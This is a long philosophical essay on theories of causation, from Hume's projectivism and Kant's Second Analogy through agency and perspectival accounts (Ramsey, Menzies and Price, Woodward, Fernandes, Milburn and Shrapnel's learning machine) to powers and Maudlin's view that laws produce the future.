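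Philosophers disagree about what Hume thought causation is. Beebee (2015), in *Causation, Projection, Inference, and Agency*, describes three readings. On one, he reduced causation to regular succession. On another, he believed in real powers that we cannot perceive. The philosopher Simon Blackburn reads him as a projectivist, for whom someone who says that smoking causes cancer is expressing a commitment to infer one thing from the other, rather than describing a tie in the world or a state of their own mind. Because the inferences may succeed or fail, such commitments can be good or bad. A projectivist can therefore say that people make mistakes about causes and correct them with evidence.

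### Why the cause comes first

Beebee thinks that projectivism of this kind can't explain the direction of causation. We infer effects from causes when we press the brake pedal to stop, but we also infer causes from effects, as when we hear a window smash downstairs and conclude that there is an intruder. If causation is only the projection of a habit of inference, it should run in both directions.

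Hume avoided this result by requiring the cause to come first. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* he called the cause's "priority of time" essential, as *What Hume Really Thought about Causation* documents. He argued against causes that are simultaneous with their effects, but apparently saw no need to argue against causes that come after them. Beebee objects that this requirement rules out backwards causation by mere stipulation, without looking at any evidence, and doesn't explain why we have a one-way concept of causation rather than a two-way concept of connection.

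Someone who believes causation is mind-independent can say that our concept of it has a direction because the relation itself does, though they may still have to explain why the relation has one. A projectivist has to explain the direction by something about us. The philosopher Frank Ramsey saw this problem in 1929 and looked for the explanation in the situation of a person deciding what to do, rather than in habit.

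### Kant's house and ship

Kant wrote that Hume had interrupted his "dogmatic slumber". He agreed with Hume that we do not perceive necessary connections and that analysing the idea of a cause will never reveal its effect. But he thought that habit could only support claims about what has happened so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008) illustrates this with Kant's example of a stone in the sun. "The stone always gets warm when the sun shines on it" describes a pattern in our perceptions, while "The sun warms the stone" adds that the warmth must follow. Kant held that we contribute this necessity through the concept of cause rather than learn it from experience.

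Kant argued for this view in the *Second Analogy*, a part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Someone looking at a house may see the roof first and the basement last. Someone watching a ship drift downstream sees it higher up the river first and lower down later. In both cases one perception follows another, yet the roof and the basement exist at the same time, while the ship occupies its two positions one after the other. We cannot tell this difference from the perceptions alone, and we cannot perceive time itself to see when each thing happened.

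Kant's solution was that the observer could have looked at the house from the bottom up, but could not have seen this ship lower down first. We can take the order of our perceptions as the order of events only if a rule fixes that order. Rosen (1997), in *The Second Analogy*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Our perceptions are successive whether or not the things we perceive are.
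2. So a series of perceptions does not by itself tell us whether we are perceiving a lasting object or an event.
3. To perceive an event, we must treat the order of the perceptions as necessary.
4. The order is necessary only if the event follows from an earlier state of affairs according to a rule.
5. To follow from an earlier state according to a rule is to be the effect of a cause.
6. So every event that we can experience has a cause, although the argument does not tell us what it is.

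Cuffaro (2019), in *Kantian and Neo-Kantian First Principles for Physical and Metaphysical Cognition*, uses a variation in which the order of events differs from the order in which someone becomes aware of them. A man by a river sees a log come round the bend, daydreams, and then notices that the log has moved on. He later recalls the drifting he half saw, and after that recalls that a sparrow landing on the log had woken him from the daydream. To put these events in their true order, he needs a rule about how the log moves, which he gets from facts such as the direction of the current. Kant claims that the man must assume in advance that some such rule exists.

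If causal rules establish the order of events in time, that seems to explain why causes come before their effects, which Hume only stipulated. But Newtonian rules work equally well in both directions of time, so they can arrange the log's positions in a series without showing which end is the beginning.

Kant did notice a related difficulty, that many causes are simultaneous with their effects. A lead ball resting on a cushion, for example, makes a hollow at the same time as it presses down. We can still tell cause from effect, he said, because a hollow follows when we lay the ball on a smooth cushion, but no lead ball follows when the cushion already has a hollow. This is a good test, and close to the modern idea of an intervention, but it relies on the familiar one-way behaviour of balls and cushions without explaining it.

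### Appearances and things in themselves

For Kant, the principle that every event has a cause applies to "appearances", meaning objects as people can experience them in space and time. He held that how things are in themselves, apart from the way they affect us, is "entirely outside our sphere of knowledge". He therefore did not claim that causation holds among things in themselves.

Kant regarded a ship's movement downstream as an objective fact for everyone whose experience has the form of ours. He did not think that causation is an illusion or a matter of opinion. In his view it depends on the general conditions of human experience, whereas on Hume's mental definition it depends on the habits of particular people.

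It is less clear whether Kant denied that things in themselves are in space and time. Paul Guyer reads him as a dogmatist who insists that they cannot be. Cuffaro follows Henry Allison in taking the doctrine to be about knowledge. On this reading, when we think of a thing "in itself" we leave out the conditions under which we could experience it, so we have no basis for attributing a place, a date or a cause to it. Kant is then agnostic about whether causation is mind-independent, which seems to me the easier position to defend.

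Interpreters also disagree about how strong the principle is. *Kant, Causation and Laws of Nature* (Hutton 2021) distinguishes the claim that every event has some cause from the claim that a universal causal law governs every event. Many English-speaking commentators have held that Kant agreed with Hume that we learn particular laws by induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this reading because Kant repeatedly says that an event follows its cause "always and necessarily".

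### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson called Kant's argument "a *non sequitur* of numbing grossness". Cao sets out the objection in *A Defense of the Second Analogy*. Suppose a ship moves from A to B, and light from both positions takes equally long to reach the observer. The observer must then see the ship at A before seeing it at B. This follows from what it means to perceive a change as it happens, and doesn't imply that anything made the ship move. Strawson accused Kant of replacing a conceptual necessity about our perceptions with a causal necessity about the event.

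In the example of Norton's dome, a mass at the top starts to slide without a cause. Anyone watching would still see it at the top before seeing it further down, so the order of their perceptions is fixed even though no rule determines the event.

Rosen replies that Strawson starts too late in the argument, by assuming that we already perceive events and asking whether they must have causes. Kant begins with a bare succession of perceptions and asks how we come to perceive events at all. He answers that we need rules for sorting the successions into events and lasting objects, and that such rules amount to causal laws. Cao similarly argues that the causal principle comes from the need to give each event a definite position in time, rather than from the irreversible order of perceptions, and that we can fix an event's position only by relating it to other events.

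This reply answers the charge of a simple blunder, but it does not establish that *every* event has a cause. Someone watching the dome could time the slide with an ordinary clock. As long as clocks and most other things behave regularly, an observer can place a few uncaused events in time. Cao also considers a person who turns on a light and then pushes a door open. Both actions come before the door opens, but only the push causes it to open. Cao answers that the rules by which we order events already pick out the push, but this answer seems to assume the distinction that needed explaining.

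The Kant scholar Gerd Buchdahl weakened the conclusion to the claim that we must always *look* for causes, with no guarantee of finding them. Rosen thinks Kant meant more than this, but finds a different problem in the stronger version. Under it, we are supposed to discover particular causal rules through experience, yet we need such rules before we can have any experience of objects and events.

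### Kantians and quantum theory

The indeterminism of quantum mechanics seriously challenged Kant's followers in the 1920s and 1930s. Werner Heisenberg concluded that quantum mechanics "proves the invalidity of the law of causality", a remark quoted in *Against the "nightmare of a mechanically determined universe"* (2023). If he was right, a principle that Kant considered a condition of all experience was false.

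The neo-Kantian philosopher Ernst Cassirer replied in *Determinism and Indeterminism in Modern Physics*, which appeared in German in 1937. He argued that the causal principle is a demand that we bring our observations under laws, not a statement about things. Quantum mechanics meets this demand because it has exact laws for probabilities. Cassirer thought we should instead give up the picture of a particle as a small object with a definite position and velocity at every moment. But if any exact law counts as causal, almost no successful theory could violate the principle, and it begins to resemble what Norton called an "empty honorific".

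Grete Hermann, a mathematician and philosopher, tried to keep more of the original idea. In a 1935 essay, she distinguished causation from predictability, arguing that we may be unable to predict the result of a measurement but still be able to identify its cause afterwards.

Cuffaro explains Hermann's reasoning with an experiment in which a photon passes through a slit in a movable screen. A physicist measures how far the screen recoils and uses the conservation of momentum to calculate the photon's momentum. The physicist can then explain the instrument's reading as the effect of a photon with this momentum interacting with the screen. This explanation is testable, because an immediate second measurement of momentum should give the same value. The physicist could have measured the screen's position instead and given a different causal account, but quantum mechanics does not allow the two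 accounts to be combined into one complete description. Hermann concluded that each account shows one aspect of the system, relative to a particular observation.

She also criticised John von Neumann's supposed proof that no hidden causes could underlie quantum results, and anticipated objections that John Bell made famous in the 1960s. But she saw no need to look for hidden causes, because quantum mechanics already supplied the causes after the fact. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), several later writers, including the historian of physics Max Jammer, criticised this retrospective notion of causation.

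Hermann's view of causation differs from Kant's. Kant wanted the state before an event to contain the condition from which the event necessarily follows, and he expected an objective description of a thing to include both its position and its momentum. Hermann gave up both requirements. Her distinction between causation and prediction is still valuable. The physicist David Bohm also wanted to keep causation without determinism.

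### Seeing one thing push another

Hume's account is partly a psychological theory, and psychologists have tested it. In *The Perception of Causality* (1946), the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed people a small square that moved towards a second square and stopped on reaching it. The second square then moved off. Observers typically reported seeing the first square push or "launch" the second. When the second square moved only after a delay of about a fifth of a second, most saw two separate movements. Michotte concluded that we perceive some causal relations directly, without learning them from repetition.

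Michotte probably exaggerated how universal the impression is. When Beasley tested a larger group of untrained observers in 1968, only about two-thirds described the launching display in causal terms. But later work supports the claim that vision is involved. Rolfs, Dambacher and Cavanagh reported in 2013 that after people had watched many launches, they were less likely to see an ambiguous display as a launch. This happened only when the display fell on the same part of the retina as the earlier ones, which would be surprising if the effect came from a change in general beliefs about collisions. Kominsky and Scholl replicated the result in 2020.

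In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble showed infants about six months old one of two films until they lost interest. One film showed a launch, and in the other the second object moved only after a half-second delay. The researchers then played each group its own film backwards. Both reversals changed the direction of movement and the order in which the objects moved, but only the reversed launch also swapped which object pushed and which was pushed. The infants who had watched the launch regained more interest, which suggests that they had noticed which object did the pushing.

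Other experiments differ on when infants begin to respond to causation. Oakes and Cohen (1990) used more realistic toys and found a response at ten months but not at six. With simpler objects, Cohen and Amsel (1998) found it at six and a quarter months but not at four months or five and a half, when infants responded to simpler features of the movement. They took this as evidence that the ability develops gradually. Mascalzoni and colleagues (2013) found that even newborns preferred to look at a launch rather than a delayed version, though they may have preferred the timing without perceiving a cause.

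The evidence counts against Hume's claim that a single collision can't suggest a causal connection, at least for adults, and it suggests that the impression of one needs little learning. But it doesn't show that the impression is accurate. Michotte's observers saw a causal connection between two squares in a display when neither square pushed the other, much as a projectivist would expect. In any case, nobody has a comparable visual impression of smoking causing cancer.

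### Where a concept comes from and whether it refers

Something in the world may correspond to the concept of cause, whether people acquire the concept through habit, inherit it or need it to have any experience. Human vision has built-in ways of judging depth, which can make a flat drawing look solid, but solid objects exist. If pushes are real and common, natural selection could well have favoured animals that see them quickly. But it could also have favoured animals that perceive causes because doing so was useful, even if causes don't exist.

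Cuffaro notes that Hermann made a similar objection to Kant. Even if space and time are forms that our minds bring to experience, she argued, it does not follow that things in themselves lack them. (Cuffaro thinks that she misread Kant here, but the objection is sound against anyone who does argue this way.)

Hume has a defence against this objection, because his argument also relies on his theory that every idea is a copy of an impression. If the theory is right, an idea's origin determines what it can be about, and an idea copied from a feeling of expectation can't represent a tie between billiard balls. But the theory now looks too restrictive, since physicists can think about electrons without any impression that resembles one. They identify electrons by their role in a theory, and one could try to identify causation in the same way, for example by its role in predicting the results of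 interventions.

### "Map" and "territory"

In *No Causation without Reification*, a recent essay on the online forum LessWrong, Worley bases the view that the mind supplies causation on the distinction between a map and the territory it represents, rather than on psychology. Worley argues that any description of the world uses a model, or map, that divides it into things such as atoms, particles and wave functions. The territory itself, in Worley's view, "just is", without any divisions, so causation exists only in the map. Worley grants that something in the territory corresponds to what we call causation, but warns against assuming that it matches our idea of it.

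One commenter replied that the argument works equally well against apples and atoms, so it shows nothing special about causation. The same commenter found it inconsistent to say that words cannot describe the territory and then say that it contains no causes. Another pointed out that the presence of a symbol on a map is no evidence that the territory lacks what the symbol stands for.

Worley answered that the point is about knowledge, and that we can say nothing about the territory without using a map. This is close to Kant's position but lacks his argument that experience requires the concept of cause in particular. Worley also accepts that the territory contains no cups or atoms, only something from which we carve them. On this view, causation could be just as real as an atom, a stronger claim than most non-fundamentalists would make.

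## The view that causation belongs to an agent's standpoint

People habitually infer causes from effects as well as effects from causes, so habits of expectation can't by themselves explain why causation runs only one way. Frank Ramsey thought that the difference between cause and effect arises from deliberation. Someone deciding whether to light a fire considers what would follow from lighting it and treats what happened beforehand as independent of the decision.

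In *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript, Ramsey treated laws of nature as rules for making judgements, of the form "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". He denied that causal necessity is a further feature of the world. In a passage that Beebee quotes, he described causal laws as sentences from which we "proceed to actions". He also distinguished the past by the fact that we can know about it without knowing our present intentions. A gardener can find out whether it rained yesterday without deciding anything, but whether the lawn will be wet at noon may depend on whether the gardener decides to water it.

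Later philosophers developed the idea independently of Ramsey's theory of laws. Van Aken (2018), in *Causal Interactionism*, traces one version to R. G. Collingwood, who in 1940 distinguished several senses of "cause". In the practical sense, found in medicine and engineering, a cause is something people can use to produce or prevent something else, as they use vitamin C to prevent scurvy. Collingwood rejected the theoretical sense, in which causes are powers in nature independent of us.

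### Means and ends

The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price gave the view its standard form in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). On their definition, an event A causes a distinct event B if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B.

They explained "effective means" in terms of *agent probabilities*. The agent probability of B given A is the probability of B supposing that someone brings about A by a free act, which is treated as having no relevant history. A is an effective means to B if this probability is higher than the agent probability of B given not-A. Price has since stressed that agent probabilities may differ from the probabilities a third-person observer would assign.

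For an observer, a low barometer reading makes a storm more probable. For an agent who pins the needle low, it doesn't, so the low reading is not a means to a storm. Lowering the air pressure would make a storm more probable, so low pressure is a means to a storm and therefore a cause of one. In this example, agent probabilities equal Pearl's *do* probabilities, but Pearl calculates his by replacing an equation in a model, whereas Menzies and Price base theirs on what a free agent should expect.

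The definition also gives causation a direction. A storm is good evidence that the pressure was low, but only because storms usually arise from low pressure. If someone could start a storm at will, it would no longer be evidence about the earlier pressure. Starting a storm is therefore not a way to make the earlier pressure low, so by this definition storms do not cause low pressure.

### The comparison with colour

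Menzies and Price defended their definition by comparing causation with colour. On one common theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. Colour is then a *secondary quality*, one that we have to explain partly by reference to human responses. They thought causation was similar, except that the relevant response is action rather than sensation. They replied to four objections, and Price revised several of these replies in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014).

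One objection is that the view confuses how we find out about causes with what causes are. Experiments are excellent evidence of causation, but thermometer readings are also excellent evidence of temperature, and nobody defines temperature as what thermometers show. Menzies and Price answered that a theory of colour can mention observers without making this mistake, because being red just is a matter of how things look. Price now prefers to call his project "philosophical anthropology" rather than metaphysics. Its aim is to explain why creatures in our situation think and speak in causal terms. This avoids the objection, but anyone who wanted to know what causation is will complain that he has dropped the question. He accepts that he owes them an answer, which he gives in other works.

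Another objection is that the definition is circular, since "bringing about" is itself a causal notion. Menzies and Price replied that people can learn what "looks red" means from samples, without a definition. Similarly, everyone learns from early childhood what bringing something about is, by doing one thing and thereby achieving another. Price concedes that this reply wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to know what a world must contain for there to be causes in it. For that purpose, explaining causation in terms of bringing about would be like saying that bricks are made from a special kind of brick. He thinks the anthropological project avoids the problem, because the theorist can describe our ancestors' actions in causal terms as long as the ancestors could be agents without using those terms or thinking of themselves as agents.

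Earthquakes present a different difficulty, because nobody can move continental plates. Menzies and Price proposed that whenever an agent can use one event to bring about another, it is because of intrinsic, non-causal features of the situation. If plates and earthquakes share such features with things people can manipulate, we may infer that the plates cause the earthquakes. Menzies and Price preferred this account to one that relies on what a superhuman agent could do.

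Woodward objected that the resemblance has to be causal. Seismologists can manipulate a small model of a fault, but small models often mislead because processes that hardly matter on a bench become important over hundreds of kilometres. A model resembles the fault in the right way only if the same causal processes operate in both. Price replied that Woodward has to make similar inferences about the inside of the Sun, where nobody will ever intervene. Whatever justifies those inferences, such as the assumption that location makes no difference to the laws, should also be available to an agency theorist. Price seems to be right about the evidence. But Woodward can allow the resemblance to be causal because he never tried to define causation in non-causal terms. The 1993 definition can't allow this if it is meant to reduce causation to something non-causal, and Price's reply works only because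 he has given up that aim.

The comparison with colour helps most with the last objection, that causation would disappear if there were no people. Sunsets were red before any animal could see them, because we apply our actual standards of redness when we describe the distant past. In the same way, we can say that asteroids caused craters before there were agents. Menzies and Price added that agents with very different powers would still recognise the same causal relations. Only beings that could think but not act, like the intelligent trees imagined by the philosopher Michael Dummett, would have no concept of cause. Price later changed his mind and now holds that agents with the opposite orientation in time would disagree with us about which events are causes.

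### Woodward's charge of subjectivism

Woodward agrees that people developed the notion of causation because they could manipulate things. But he holds that a relationship that supports manipulation would still exist if nobody could exploit it, or if there were no people. In a passage that Price quotes, he writes that denying this would credit human beings with "god-like powers". He also asks why evolution would have produced animals that distinguish causes from correlations if the world contained only correlations, since projecting that distinction onto the world would be "wasteful and gratuitous".

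Price answers the evolutionary question with an analogy to the distinction between "here" and "there". No place is "here" in itself, but a walker with a perfect map is still lost without knowing which point on it is "here". The distinction is useful to creatures that have a location, so it is not surprising that they make it. Price thinks that agents similarly need to distinguish means from ends.

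In *Causal Perspectivalism*, Price (2005) argued that many everyday concepts, including causal ones, depend on the user's situation more than they first seem to. He answered the charge about god-like powers by comparing causes with foreigners. People on each side of a border correctly call those on the other side foreigners. Foreigners don't vanish when we stop thinking about them, and a census can count them, but nobody is foreign except relative to some country. A perspectivalist can therefore accept that causes exist when nobody is thinking about them and still hold that the distinction between cause and effect depends on a standpoint.

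Price defines the agent's standpoint by dividing the world as the agent sees it into what is open to choice and what is fixed. Everything the agent knows or could find out before choosing has to count as fixed. In his words, "control trumps a claim to knowledge", because nobody can base a decision on a fact while treating that fact as something the decision will determine.

Agents may draw this line in different places, even in ordinary life. Suppose a patient dies for lack of antibiotics. The patient would have survived if a stranger from a distant city had arrived with the drug, but we don't usually count the stranger's absence as a cause of death. Woodward explains that we don't treat the visit as a "serious possibility", and admits that this makes causal judgements slightly subjective. Price says we treat the stranger's behaviour as fixed, and sees the case as a familiar example of judgements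 that vary with the agent's standpoint.

The example seems too weak to establish perspectivalism. Two people who disagree about the stranger can agree about what would have happened if the stranger had come or if the doctor had prescribed the drug. They differ over which possibilities deserve attention, and even someone who thinks causation is wholly mind-independent can accept that. Price needs a case in which two agents disagree about which event depends on the other, so he relies on agents whose orientation in time is the opposite of ours.

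Woodward's other criticism is that free acts can mislead, as in the drug trial where patients recover because of their hopes rather than the drug. A doctor may also choose freely, yet be unconsciously inclined to give the drug to healthier patients. Price thinks Woodward is "entirely right" that the theory needs the stricter notion of an intervention, but he points out that colour judgements need correction too. In an example by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, a man in a tie shop learns to allow for unusual lighting when judging a tie's colour. Similarly, Woodward himself suggests that people treat their own voluntary acts as interventions by default. A baby whose leg is tied by a string to a mobile will usually be right to conclude that kicking moves the mobile, and people can learn about the exceptions later.

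The two kinds of correction may have different bases. It is correct to call the tie blue because it looks blue to normal observers in daylight, so the standard still refers to observers. Crediting the drug is wrong because the drug has no effect on the illness apart from the patients' hopes, and this standard refers to no agent. Price would say that the second standard still depends on what agents in our situation could do, but that is the point in dispute.

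Van Aken argues that the two philosophers largely agree. On his reading, both reject the idea that causation is objective in an absolute sense, and Woodward's theory also depends on agency, though on deliberate reasoning rather than bodily movement. But the role of reasoning in causal models doesn't by itself show that causal relations depend on agents. Astronomers have to reason deliberately to model the planets, and their orbits don't depend on that reasoning.

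### Why an agent's own decision has to be open

*A Deliberative Account of Causation* (Fernandes 2016) bases a theory of deliberation on two conditions. An agent's beliefs must not settle how she will decide, but given her beliefs, her decision must settle what she will do. Suppose Tamsin is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If her evidence had already convinced her that she would decide to take it, leaving it behind would no longer be an option for her, and she would have nothing to deliberate about. If she expected to go out without it whatever she decided, deciding would be pointless.

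These conditions are compatible with deterministic laws. A scientist who knew enough about Tamsin's brain might predict her decision. She is free in the sense that her own beliefs leave the decision open while she deliberates. The philosophers David Velleman, James Joyce and Jenann Ismael also explain agents' freedom in terms of belief, but they appeal to an agent's justification for forming beliefs that evidence does not constrain. Fernandes objects that this relies on an unexplained ability to believe at will.

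Fernandes then explains causation in terms of deliberation. Events of type A cause events of type B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in "proper deliberation", would be good evidence that B occurs. For example, taking an umbrella causes Tamsin to stay dry if and only if her deciding to take it in order to stay dry would be good evidence that she will.

The account has to explain why such decisions are not evidence about the past. Fernandes considers a case where one gene causes both smoking and cancer, and Gina is deciding whether to smoke. In the general population, not smoking would be evidence of not having the gene. But if Gina decides not to smoke *in order* not to have the gene, her decision is little evidence about her genes, because people with and without the gene could both reason this way. Following Price, Fernandes argues more generally that because deliberation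 comes before decision, it undermines the evidence a decision would otherwise provide about earlier events, but not about later ones. Fernandes explains why deliberation comes first by appealing to the physics that gives us better access to the past than to the future.

She claims to explain better than Woodward why anyone should care about causes. Woodward defines control and causation in the same terms, so he can't explain why one matters by connecting it to the other. On her account, causal relations matter because they correspond to the evidence that agents need to make good decisions.

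Unlike Price, Fernandes makes a claim about causal relations themselves and not only about our concept of them. But "if and only if" leaves open which side depends on the other. A perfect thermometer would read 20 degrees if and only if the room were at 20 degrees, but the room's temperature would not depend on the thermometer. Someone who believes in mind-independent causes could accept her account and say that good deliberators track those causes. A perspectivalist also has to show that one can define "proper" deliberation without mentioning causes. In the trial of the useless drug, a doctor's decision to give it for the sake of recovery would be good evidence of recovery. If we can exclude this case only by requiring that the evidence not come from another causal route, the account can't explain what causation is, though it may still explain why causation matters.

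### A machine that learns by acting

An agent can be a machine as well as a human being. In *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) describe a simple machine that they call a causal agent. It occupies a limited region of space and has sensors that its surroundings can change and actuators that can change its surroundings. It records sensor readings and actions in a memory, and a learning component comes to represent the correlations between them. A source of low-entropy energy keeps the system away from thermal equilibrium.

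The machine needs its energy source because an accurate sensor must have lower entropy than the unknown state it measures, and an actuator in equilibrium with its surroundings can't control them. Rovelli similarly concludes that any agent that makes choices must turn some free energy (energy available for doing work) into heat. The machine also has a built-in asymmetry. An actuator starts in a high-energy state, like a drawn bow, and does work on the world when it acts, while a sensor stays in a low-energy state, like a bell at rest, until the world does work on it.

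A machine needs to act, as well as sense, to discover what depends on its actions. Milburn and Shrapnel point out that a Mars rover's temperature and light readings would rise and fall together, although changes in one reading don't cause changes in the other.

In their main example, the machine emits particles towards a small hill (a region where a particle's potential energy is higher). Low-energy particles come back because they can't get over the hill, while high-energy particles cross it and never return. At first, the machine emits both kinds equally often. It records each particle's energy and whether it came back.

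Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans (2023), in *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism*, give an explicit rule for the learning. Let p be the probability that the next particle has high energy. If a particle returns, p stays the same. If a particle is lost, feedback changes p to

p × (1 − λ)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the feedback. After N losses, starting from one half, p is therefore ½(1 − λ)ᴺ. If λ is 0.1, for example, p is about 17% after ten losses and just under 5% after 22. The machine loses less and less energy, though noise prevents it from ever eliminating errors completely.

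A slightly more elaborate machine predicts whether each particle will return. It multiplies a number representing the particle's energy by an adjustable weight, adds an adjustable bias and converts the result into a probability. If the hill is so high that every particle returns, or so low that none does, the weight settles near zero, because the choice of energy makes no difference. If only low-energy particles return, the weight settles at a clearly nonzero value. Milburn and colleagues say that the causal relations "just are" these internal settings.

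### Inside and outside the machine

In the 2020 paper, Milburn and Shrapnel argue that causal relations appear only when one describes the machine from the inside. This description includes the machine's records of its actions and sensations, and the causal relation is the relation between these records that the learning component represents. The outside description averages over the records and contains a heat source that has become colder and an absorber beyond the hill that now warms up more slowly. They say causal relations play no role in this description, which involves "only thermodynamics".

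This doesn't follow. They define the outside description as one that leaves out the records, so it must also leave out relations between the records. But they also say that the records are objective physical states, so an engineer with suitable probes could read them without being the agent, or an agent of the same kind.

The outside description also seems to contain its own causal relations. Doing work on the source makes it emit fewer high-energy particles, which slows the heating of the absorber. Milburn and Shrapnel describe this themselves when explaining their diagram of the outside view. An engineer could test the claim by turning the power supply up and down, without knowing anything about the machine's memory.

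It is also hard to accept that the causal relation is the machine's internal setting rather than something the setting represents. The hill turned back low-energy particles before the machine had recorded anything. If someone lowered the hill overnight, the machine would keep predicting returns that no longer happened until it had learned from the new results. We would naturally say that its settings were wrong about what causes a particle to return, which makes sense only if there is something outside the machine for them to be wrong about.

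In the 2023 version, Milburn and colleagues replace the contrast between inside and outside with one between a fine-grained description, which follows the fluctuating states of a single machine, and an averaged description, which gives the probabilities of those states. Both are third-person descriptions, and the learned relation appears in both. In the fine-grained description, the machine's settings come to fluctuate around particular values, and in the averaged description, the spread of possible settings narrows around the same values. Only the dependence on hardware remains perspectival. Machines of the same construction in the same environment learn the same relations, and a machine can model only what its actuators can change and its sensors can detect.

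Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, use the machine to examine the charge that agency theories are too human-centred. Their example shows that an agency theory needn't mention human beings. But differences in hardware may affect only which causal relations a machine can discover. One machine might be able to vary only the energy of its particles, and another only the height of the hill. They would learn different things, but both would be right, since a particle's return depends on both.

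Price pointed out to Milburn and Shrapnel that their machine does not deliberate about its actions and may choose them at random during learning. They admit that their model is too simple to account for volition. The machine can show how a physical system might learn from its own interventions, but it leaves out volition, which was Ramsey's starting point when he called an agent's present action "the only ultimate contingency".

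### Force and acceleration

In *Causal Stance*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue that physics and causal reasoning differ in the language they use. Their main subject is whether minds can affect bodies, but they begin with Newton's second law. Physicists write f = ma, where f is force, m is mass and a is acceleration. They say that from the standpoint of manipulation it is natural to write the structural equation a := f/m, because people usually change a body's acceleration by changing the force on it. They don't claim that physics denies causation, and they allow that physicists may one day explain this asymmetry.

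Engineers sometimes control the acceleration instead. The operator of a centrifuge sets the speed of rotation, which fixes the rider's acceleration, and the wall then pushes on the rider with whatever force that acceleration requires. Here f := ma would be the natural form. The direction depends on which quantity the operator can set, as a perspectivalist would expect. But the operator can set that quantity because of how the motor and wall are built, which is a fact about the machine.

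## The view that causation is a basic ingredient of nature

Fundamentalists think that causal facts exist at the lowest level of physics, as well as in devices such as a centrifuge, whose motor and wall determine which quantity its operator can set. In their view, particles, laws or spacetime have causal features that nothing deeper explains, though they disagree about which of these to start from.

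### Powers and capacities

If two one-kilogram spheres were at rest in otherwise empty space, each with about 540 million surplus electrons, gravity would pull them together and their like charges would push them apart. The two forces would cancel at any distance, so the spheres would stay still. This behaviour fits neither "like charges move apart" nor "masses move together". Yet if one sphere lost its surplus electrons, the two would begin to drift towards each other, so the charge must have been affecting them even while they were still.

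Nancy Cartwright argued in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989) that scientists attribute stable *capacities* to things. A thing keeps its capacities from one situation to another, even where something else masks their usual result. Other philosophers speak of *powers*, which are properties whose nature is to make their bearers behave in certain ways in certain circumstances, as a soluble substance dissolves in water. Alexander Bird thinks that the fundamental properties of physics are powers. For him, part of what it is to have negative charge is to repel other negative charges, so electrons could not attract each other and still be negatively charged. On a pure regularity view, electrons do repel each other, but nothing in them makes them do so.

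Cartwright also thinks that causal laws hold only in limited and sometimes artificial settings, which she calls "nomological machines" (Weaver 2025, in the Cambridge Element *Causation in Physics*). A well-shielded laboratory experiment is one example. Outside such settings, things keep their capacities, but there may be no simple regularity for a law to describe.

A standard complaint about powers comes from a joke by Molière, in which a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". Explaining repulsion by a power to repel can look just as empty. Defenders reply that one power explains many different results. The charge that holds the two spheres apart would also make them swerve if they moved through a magnetic field. But a Humean can claim that the equations of electromagnetism explain the same range of results, without adding that charge is a power.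 The two sides still disagree about whether a perfectly reliable pattern needs something further to explain it.

Kistler points out that powers are causal by definition, so they can't explain causation in other terms. A fundamentalist can accept this. He also mentions difficulties for Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum's version of the theory, which holds that causes are always simultaneous with their effects and that powers combine like vectors. It is unclear how simultaneous causes could make up a process that takes decades, such as a smoker developing lung cancer. And the joint effect of two causes, such as two drugs, is often not the sum of their separate effects.

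Powers also leave the direction of causation unexplained, at least in simple cases. In a film of two like charges flying apart, the charges speed up. In the reversed film, they approach each other and slow down, so they still repel. The power to repel is the same in both directions of time, so it doesn't explain why effects come later than causes.

David Armstrong placed necessity in laws instead of things. He regarded a law as a relation between kinds of states of affairs. Guillotining, for example, necessitates decapitation, and each particular execution is an instance of that relation. Kistler repeats an objection from Bas van Fraassen, who asked why a relation between two kinds should determine what happens to any particular person. Tim Maudlin avoids this question by declining to analyse laws.

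### Laws that produce the future

Maudlin counts both laws and the direction of time among the basic ingredients of the world. He describes the universe as "generated from a beginning and guided towards its future by physical law". *Laws of Physics* (2023) separates three commitments in this picture: that all fundamental laws are about how things change over time, that they explain by producing later states from earlier ones, and that the direction of time is fundamental. Someone who accepts all three need not worry that the equations look the same in both directions of time, because production gets its direction from time itself.

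Production is not much like everyday causation, however. Weaver quotes Maudlin as saying that the cause of an event is its entire backward light cone, meaning everything from which a signal could have reached it. A coroner who attributes a death to arsenic therefore still needs some further account of why the arsenic matters more than the rest of the light cone.

It is also surprisingly hard to say what produces what. The laws can't produce the state at the next moment, because there is no next moment, as Russell argued about causes and effects. Nor can the state at a single moment do all the producing. It includes the position of every body but arguably not its velocity, which is a rate of change and so depends on positions at other moments. Sebens (2024), in *How do Laws Produce the Future?*, solves both problems by using arbitrarily short stretches of time. He defines a body's past velocity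 from its present position x(t) and its position slightly earlier:

v(t) = the limit, as δ shrinks to zero, of [x(t) − x(t − δ)] / δ

He then defines its acceleration by looking slightly ahead:

a(t) = the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of [v(t + ε) − v(t)] / ε

Suppose a stone has fallen 5t² metres after t seconds. Its average speed over the last tenth of the first second is 9.5 metres per second, and over the last hundredth it is 9.95. As the interval shrinks, the average approaches 10 metres per second, which is the stone's past velocity. Its acceleration, 10 metres per second per second, describes how that velocity is about to change. In Newton's second law, the present force and mass are then the input, and the output is a change that extends into the immediate future.

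This gives the production view definite content, but it does not show that production occurs. For smooth motion, Newton's law works just as well if one defines a *future* velocity and asks how it changes towards the past. Someone who believed that later states produce earlier ones could use the same mathematics with the labels "past" and "future" swapped.

Sebens also requires the laws to determine either a unique future or definite probabilities for different futures. Newton's three laws do neither for Norton's dome. A defender of production has to exclude such cases or accept that the laws sometimes fail to determine even the probabilities of different futures.

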